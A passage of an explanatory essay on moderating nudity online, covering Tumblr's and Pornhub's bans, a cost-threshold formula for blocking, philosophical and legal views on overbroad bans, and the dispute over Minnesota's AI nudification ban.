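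Visits to Tumblr fell 29%, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019, according to PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019). Without a comparison with similar sites, it is impossible to say how much of the drop the ban caused. *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure* (Pilipets and Paasonen, 2022) describes the rapid loss of communities that users had built over a decade, and *The demise of #NSFW* (Sybert, 2021) analyses 238 posts in which users fought the ban. The filter also mistakenly blocked Tumblr's own examples of permitted images and a picture of a hand producing a fingerprint.

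These sources document the ban's negative effects. Neither study was designed to measure whether Tumblr had fewer abuse images or non-consensual images afterwards, although abuse images had prompted Apple to act.

Later events suggest the ban was broader than it had to be. Dazed reported that in 2022 Tumblr allowed nudity again if users labelled it, but still forbade explicit sex. Tumblr still depended on Apple and the card companies, so they were evidently willing to tolerate some nudity by then.

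Pornhub responded to outside pressure by checking uploaders instead. In December 2020, after a New York Times exposé of underage and non-consensual videos, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the site. Pornhub removed every video from unverified users, as many as 10 million according to Axios' *Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle* (2020). Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (2025) that Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, some of the demand moved to less regulated fringe sites, where visits rose by 55%, while visits to mainstream competitors rose by 10%. The study measured visits, so it cannot show whether fewer abusive videos were in circulation.

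### Legal duties

Some governments punish platforms for hosting pornography. Indonesia blocked Tumblr over it, according to EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*. But recent American and European laws mostly concern consent and age. The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate images. Britain's Crime and Policing Act requires companies to hash such images and share the hashes. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against them. The ban is due to apply from 2 December.

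Britain's age checks do not require platforms to remove pornography either. Users of Reddit, Discord and Bluesky can still see adult material once they have proved their age (Cugini, 2025, *The era of internet age verification is here*).

These laws give platforms a strong reason to prohibit non-consensual images and child abuse material and to limit what children can see, but they do not require platforms to remove every adult nude. A general ban may still be the cheapest way to comply, since a company that allows no pornography has fewer ages to check and probably fewer urgent complaints to handle. Mullenweg said the obstacles to running an adult social network include checking ages and identities and keeping those records secure. Hosting a museum's nudes would add to those costs only if a regulator classed them as pornography.

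## How to weigh wrongful blocks against indirect benefits

A general ban on nudity removes some stolen photographs that no narrower rule would catch, but it also removes portraits that people chose to post of themselves. In decision theory, whether the ban is justified depends on how likely it is that each rule would leave up a stolen photograph or remove a chosen portrait, and on how harmful each of those mistakes is.

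### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that one particular picture is forbidden. (In the earlier formula for precision, *p* stood for prevalence across all pictures.) Let *B* be the cost of wrongly blocking a permitted picture and *M* the cost of missing a forbidden one. Blocking the picture is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *pM*. Blocking is therefore better when

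*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *M*. If a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss (*B* = 4, *M* = 1), a company should block only pictures that are more than 80% likely to be forbidden. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block (*B* = 1, *M* = 9), it should block anything above 10%. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the equivalent threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

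A classifier's score can be used as *p* only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the pictures that score 0.8 are forbidden. A network trained on equal numbers of pornographic and ordinary pictures will usually score real uploads too high, because forbidden pictures were much more common in its training data than they are among real uploads.

In the earlier example of a million images, 5,000 of them forbidden, moving from the highest of the three thresholds to the middle one caught 750 more forbidden images but blocked 7,960 more permitted ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 10.6 times as bad as a wrongful block, so even a company that considers a miss nine times as bad should keep the highest threshold of the three. If a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss, all three thresholds are worse than no filter, since even the highest wrongly blocks 1,990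 images to catch 4,000.

A warning label is a third option. Suppose labelling a permitted post does 0.5 units of harm, because some people never press the button to view it, and labelling a prohibited post leaves 0.3 of the harm of a miss. With *B* = 4 and *M* = 1, the expected harm of labelling is 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, so labelling is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.42 and 0.92.

| Chance that the picture is forbidden | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of labelling it | Cost of blocking it | Best choice |
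|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.80 | Leave up |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.60 | Label |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.20 | Block |

Labels don't suit every kind of picture. Suppose a label does harm *L* to a permitted post, a block does harm *B*, and a label leaves a share *k* of the harm from missing a prohibited post. A label is then the best choice for some range of probabilities only if *L*/*B* + *k* is less than 1. In the table, that sum is 0.425. For a stolen intimate photograph, a label might leave 90% of the harm, since people can still open the picture. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 0.5, the sum is 1.4, so the company should either block the photograph or leave it alone.

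### What belongs in the cost of a miss

The formula assumes that blocking a forbidden picture does no harm, which is false when the picture has no victim. Instagram may have applied its rule correctly when it removed Erin O'Connor's pregnancy portraits, but she still lost her post, and it is unclear what harm the removal prevented.

Before choosing a threshold, then, a company has to decide whether to forbid that kind of picture at all. Let *s* be the share of such pictures that show someone who did not consent, *H* the harm of leaving one of those up, *C* what a consenting person loses when the company removes their picture, and *V* the average cost to people who would rather not have seen it. Forbidding the whole kind is worthwhile only if

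*sH* + *V* > (1 − *s*)*C*

Suppose the harm of showing one non-consensual picture (*H*) is 500 times the harm of blocking one consensual picture (*C*), setting aside effects on viewers for now. The ban's benefit then equals its harm if one in 501 of the pictures it blocks is non-consensual. The ban does more good than harm if the share is higher, such as one in 100, and more harm than good if it is lower, such as one in 1,000. Meta doesn't publish this share for its own ban.

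*H* should include only harm that a narrower measure, such as matching victims' fingerprints, would have failed to prevent.

*s* is practically zero for a drawing that shows no real person, so the case for a ban depends on *V* and any wider concern for public morals. Philosophers of law have long argued about how much either should count.

### Harm, shared morality and offence

A charity might post a labelled drawing of a woman's bare chest, including the nipples, with arrows showing how to feel for a lump. Meta's standard allows this behind a warning label, but the company wrongly removed six similar drawings in late 2024.

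In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". He meant this principle to limit public opinion as well as the law, so it can reasonably be applied to a company that controls what billions of people see. He did not count dislike of someone's conduct as harm. Since the drawing harms nobody, Mill would permit it.

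Mill's view of a warning label is less obvious. He allowed society to forbid indecent acts in public but said little about which acts he meant, so his discussion of poisons is more useful. Some people buy poison to commit murder, but many have good uses for it, and a ban would stop both. Mill therefore opposed a ban but accepted a label stating the danger, because he thought no buyer could want not to know about it. A label on the charity's drawing is similar if it only describes the picture. It is harder to defend if it discourages people who would have benefited from looking.

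Patrick Devlin, an English judge, rejected Mill's principle in a 1959 lecture that he later published in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He was responding to a government committee that had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may protect its morality by law just as it protects its government. He proposed asking what an ordinary juror would consider immoral to find out what that morality forbids, and he required real disgust or indignation, not just disapproval. He also wanted the law to tolerate as much freedom as the society could withstand.

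The drawing probably passes Devlin's test in Britain, where a cancer charity's advice would disgust few jurors. It might fail in a country where most people find any picture of a breast indecent. Devlin also assumes one society with one morality. Meta's users live in nearly every country, so to base a single worldwide rule on shared morality, Meta would have to choose whose morality to enforce.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied most fully to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty, but saw no evidence that it would collapse if people broke its sexual rules. He compared the claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart also accused Devlin of treating a change in a society's morality as its destruction. Devlin answered that he had claimed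 only that immorality can threaten a society, not that every immoral act does.

Hart accepted laws against public indecency because they protect people from a shock to their feelings. But he refused to count the distress people feel merely from knowing that others are doing something they dislike. If that distress justified a ban, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. Hart would therefore permit the drawing. He might accept a label for viewers who come across it unexpectedly, but he would give no weight to someone upset that it is available behind the label.

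Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, thought that offence could sometimes justify a criminal law even when nobody was harmed. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asked readers to imagine a bus on which other passengers do increasingly disgusting things, and to decide when the law should step in. He weighed how serious the offence was against how reasonable the conduct was. An offence is more serious if it is intense, lasts a long time and would affect most people, and less serious if people can easily avoid it or chose to risk it. Conduct is more reasonable if it matters to the person or to society, and less so if the person could do it elsewhere just as well or is acting out of spite.

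The drawing is an easy case under Feinberg's tests. Any offence is mild and ends when the viewer scrolls on, and the information is valuable. The charity could post the drawing on its own website instead, but would not reach people who weren't looking for it. A label makes the offence even easier to avoid. Feinberg thought offence from a book on a shop shelf was easy to avoid because nobody has to open it. Whether to require a label depends on how many people it would spare offence and how many it would deter from viewing the drawing.

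These writers were mostly concerned with punishment. Removing a post is much milder than a prison sentence, so a platform needs less justification than a court. But all of them would require some reason to remove the drawing, and only Devlin's view could provide one, if society found the drawing disgusting.

### Objections to adding up costs

Adding up harms and benefits does not show who is harmed. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who judge an action by its total effects, ignore the distinction between persons. A thousand wrongful removals count the same in a simple sum whether they affect a thousand people once each or a hundred people ten times each. Wrongful removals by nudity filters tend to follow the second pattern, because the filters make more mistakes on pictures of women and some artists and health educators post mostly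 such pictures. Repeated removals also do more harm per post, because they can lead to someone losing their account.

A company can account for part of this objection by increasing *B* for people it has repeatedly wronged. If *B* is 4 for someone's first wrongful removal, their threshold would be 0.8. If several successful appeals raised *B* to 19, the threshold would rise to 0.95. This would help many women without requiring software to guess anyone's sex. But a user could exploit it by posting permitted nudes to earn a lenient threshold and then posting pornography. Increasing *B* also doesn't settle whether it is fair to burden a few people for the benefit of many.

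Another objection is that free expression is a right, so no amount of mild discomfort can outweigh it. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that rights protect people even when overriding them would benefit the majority. He distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want others to have or do, and thought that counting the second gives some people a say over how others live. On this view, a person's wish to avoid seeing nudes should count, but their wish that nobody else see them should not.

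The rights argument is strongest when the only harm an image could do is to offend. It doesn't settle cases where the person in a photograph may not have consented, because that person has a right to privacy. Someone still has to decide how much risk of violating each right to accept. Criminal courts face the same problem, because everyone agrees that innocent people have a right not to be convicted, but courts will convict some of them under any standard of proof short of certainty.

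People can claim an indirect benefit for almost any ban. A ban on all photographs of people would catch every non-consensual nude, including those that a nudity classifier misses. Since a wider ban always catches at least as much as a narrower one inside it, the total benefit is a poor argument for breadth. It is better to compare the benefit each extension adds with the legitimate images it blocks. Extending a ban from nude photographs to anatomical drawings, for example, adds almost no benefit and removes a great deal of health education.

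Defenders of broad rules can fairly reply that targeted rules also fail, and that victims are harmed when they do. Meta's rule on non-consensual imagery required a sign that consent was missing, and Meta left up an apparently fake video of a woman because it found none. Replacing a nudity ban with that rule would mean fewer wrongful removals but more missed victims. Demanding precise evidence of an indirect benefit can also be unfair, because the victims a ban protects may never learn that anyone tried to post their pictures.

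Offended viewers also count, and there may be many of them. If 200,000 people see a post and it bothers 2% of them, that is 4,000 people. If each one's discomfort is a thousandth as bad as the charity's loss from a removal, their total discomfort is four times that loss. But viewers who benefit count as well. If 1,000 of them each gain something worth a hundredth of the charity's loss, their total gain is ten times that loss, and removing the post does more harm than good. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A label would also spare viewers most of the discomfort.

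### American law on broad bans

The First Amendment limits what American governments may ban, not what Meta may remove. But courts applying it have had to decide when a law may forbid harmless material in order to reach harmful material. Normally, people can challenge a law only as it applies to them. In free-speech cases, a court can strike down the whole law for *overbreadth* if it has too many unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Courts allow this because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution.

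In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act, which had made it a crime to knowingly send or display "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to under-18s online. The Court accepted the aim of protecting children but noted that the wording could cover discussions of safe sex and artistic images of nudes, the kinds of material that nudity filters overblock. The Act had a defence for people who checked ages, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the Court accepted findings that most non-commercial speakers could not afford age checks at the time, so a small health charity, for example, would have had to risk prosecution or stay silent.

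*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) considered whether indirect benefits could justify a ban on lawful images. Congress had banned images that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, even if the pictures were computer-generated or the actors were adults. The government argued that such images encouraged abusers and made it harder to prosecute people for pictures of real children, because defendants could claim their images were artificial. The Court rejected these arguments and said the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

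If that principle applied to platforms, it would rule out banning consensual nudes in order to catch stolen ones. But the Court also doubted that artificial images were then good enough to replace real ones. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that a narrow ban might become justified if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child. Image generators have made that much more likely.

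In 2004, the US Supreme Court considered a law to protect children online and thought voluntary filtering software might be less burdensome and more effective than the age checks of the time. A home filter can wrongly block a page about contraception, but a parent can switch it off, whereas a criminal law applies to everyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which concerned a Texas law requiring commercial websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The outcome depended largely on how much the state had to prove. Under *strict scrutiny*, a government must show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the aim need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

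Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Thomas, writing for them, reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do this, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. He wrote that the laws in the older cases were different because they had effectively banned the material for adults too. Texas did not have to show that filters on children's devices would work less well. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority accepted that such alternatives might work as well or better.

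Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented. According to SCOTUSblog, Kagan argued that the Texas law impedes adults' access to protected speech based on the speech's content, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. She thought the law might well have survived that test, but wanted Texas to show that it had no less restrictive option. Adults may also avoid a lawful site if they have to hand over identifying information that someone could sell, steal or demand in court.

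The Texas law probably doesn't apply to the website of a museum or cancer charity, because sexual material harmful to minors is unlikely to make up a third of its content. The decision matters more for other laws, because if courts treat a burden on lawful pictures as incidental, a legislature no longer has to show that a narrower rule would fail.

### Necessity and proportionality

International human-rights law uses a different test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a government to restrict expression only if the restriction is set out in a clear law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary for that aim. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, adds that the restriction must be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, is the least intrusive way to achieve it, and is justified by the interest it protects.

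Protecting public morals is a legitimate aim under the treaty, which seems to favour Devlin, but the committee has said that restrictions for this purpose must not be based on the principles of a single tradition. A platform therefore could not justify a worldwide ban on breast diagrams by citing one country's customs.

This test differs from adding up harms because a rule must pass each part separately. A ban that prevents a lot of harm still fails if a narrower rule would prevent the same harm. Removing the charity's drawing fails because a label would protect unwilling viewers almost as well. Removing an unidentified nude photograph is more defensible if the platform cannot otherwise find out whether it was stolen.

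The treaty binds governments, but the Oversight Board also applies its standards to Meta, relying on UN principles that set out voluntary responsibilities for businesses. In the Brazilian breast cancer case, the Board considered the rights to health, privacy and equal treatment along with free expression. Meta's stated values include safety and privacy as well as giving people a voice, and the Board found that neither safety nor privacy was a reason to remove the post. It thought the post improved safety by making medical information easier to find, and saw no sign that anyone in the photographs had not consented.

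Meta had argued that it made no difference whether software or a person had removed the post, and asked the Board to consider only the outcome. The Board disagreed. It wrote that when software alone enforces a policy, the policy is "essentially embedded into code" and may be inseparable from it. This challenges the distinction between an enforcement error and an overbroad rule, though the distinction still matters for the remedy. If a filter removes every picture of a certain kind and nobody reviews its decisions, users are in effect banned from posting such pictures, even if the written rule allows them.

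The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to apply their own rules proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. It does not define how many wrongful removals would be disproportionate.

### Douek's argument about errors

Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that platforms make too many decisions to get them all right. A company that moderates millions of posts a day can only choose which errors to make more often. Douek thinks it should choose openly, weighing how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it does. In early 2020, for example, some platforms warned users to expect more mistakes as software took over from human reviewers.

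In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that appeals about individual posts do little to correct the choices that cause errors, such as how a company designs its software and where it sets its thresholds. For instance, reviewers can restore a painting without changing the classifier that flagged it.

Individual cases can still expose faults that nobody was looking for, as the Brazilian breast cancer case did. A company might also use the fact that some errors are inevitable as an excuse for making too many. Outsiders can criticize which errors a company chose to accept only if it publishes enough to show that choice.

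It would help to know what share of the pictures scoring just above the threshold really broke the rule. If 60% did, the company is acting as if a wrongful block were 1.5 times as bad as missing a violation. Users could then argue that the ratio should be higher for health posts or lower for suspected hidden-camera pictures. They can't work out the ratio from Meta's overall precision of about 92%, because that figure also includes the obvious violations.

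### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

A legal dispute in Minnesota raises the same problems for image generators. The state enacted a ban on "nudification" technology on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect.

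The ban in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* covers anyone who controls a website, app or program that lets users nudify a picture. To nudify means to create or alter a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that was not visible in the original. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the person depicted can sue for damages. The ban exempts tools that demand substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, but it has no exemption for consent, medicine or art.

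The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the testimony of three women. A man they knew and trusted had made pornographic images of them, and one said he had used pictures of more than 80 others. Another missed two months of work and went into debt. The memorandum argues that the harm begins when someone makes such an image, so laws against sharing it come too late. Those laws also depend on someone finding the image and identifying its maker, and more than half of victims don't know who was responsible, according to evidence given to the legislature.

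The state also cites xAI's own figures against it. The company said that in 2026 it had made more than 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material and suspended 50,000 accounts. These numbers depend partly on how hard xAI looks for abuse, but they show that existing laws had not stopped the abuse.

xAI accepts that Minnesota may prohibit people from sharing fake nudes of others without consent, CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology* reports. It objects that the ban goes much further. The state's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", so it could cover men without shirts and people in swimsuits. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *Minnesota's Nudification Ban Could Punish People Over Parodies and Stripped-Down Selfies*, adds that a service could be liable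 for putting a user in a bikini at that user's own request. It could also be liable if someone got round its safeguards.

The state's lawyers reply that the ban leaves other ways to make every lawful picture: an adult who wants a nude of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop. They also say that parody is exempt because a reasonable person would not believe it. They distinguish a swimmer who chose to be photographed in trunks from a fully dressed person whom software has put in trunks. That is a good argument for covering swimsuits when the person did not agree, but it does not explain why the ban should also apply when the person did.

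Minnesota already had a narrower law, against sharing private sexual images, which its Supreme Court upheld in 2020. *Nudification stories* (Masnick and Moody) attributes the ruling to safeguards that included a requirement that the person had not consented and exemptions for protected speech such as journalism. The new ban lacks both of these safeguards. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, told MPR News (*First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026) that xAI has strong arguments, the most important probably being the lack of a consent requirement. He still thought the ban would be easier to defend than a Californian law on election deepfakes, much of which a court had blocked, because the Californian law restricted political speech.

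The threshold formula shows why the penalty could lead to overblocking. Suppose a company earns $1 from each permitted request it fulfils and pays the maximum penalty for each forbidden one. To protect its profits, it should refuse any request with more than a one in 500,001 chance of being forbidden. Even if the state penalised only one violation in 1,000, the threshold would be one in 501, or about 0.2%. A filter that strict would refuse many requests the ban does not cover, probably including a diagram of a breast examination that shows no identifiable person.

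No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" is overbroad. In September, a district judge refused to suspend the ban because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October, a federal appeals court suspended it during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

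The argument for blocking images because software cannot observe consent is much stronger for undressing tools than for nude photographs on Instagram. When someone uploads a picture of a clothed woman and asks software to undress her, she probably did not agree, as the requests to AI Forensics' decoy editors suggest. A broad ban would therefore block relatively few harmless requests, but it could still block some useful ones. For example, a clinic could break Minnesota's ban by offering a tool that shows a patient, from her own clothed photograph, how her chest might look after breast reconstruction, even with her written consent. Minnesota could avoid this by exempting services that verify the consent of the person shown, and could spare companies the largest penalties if they take reasonable precautions. Some people would forge consent, so the exemption would let through some of the images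 the present ban is meant to stop.
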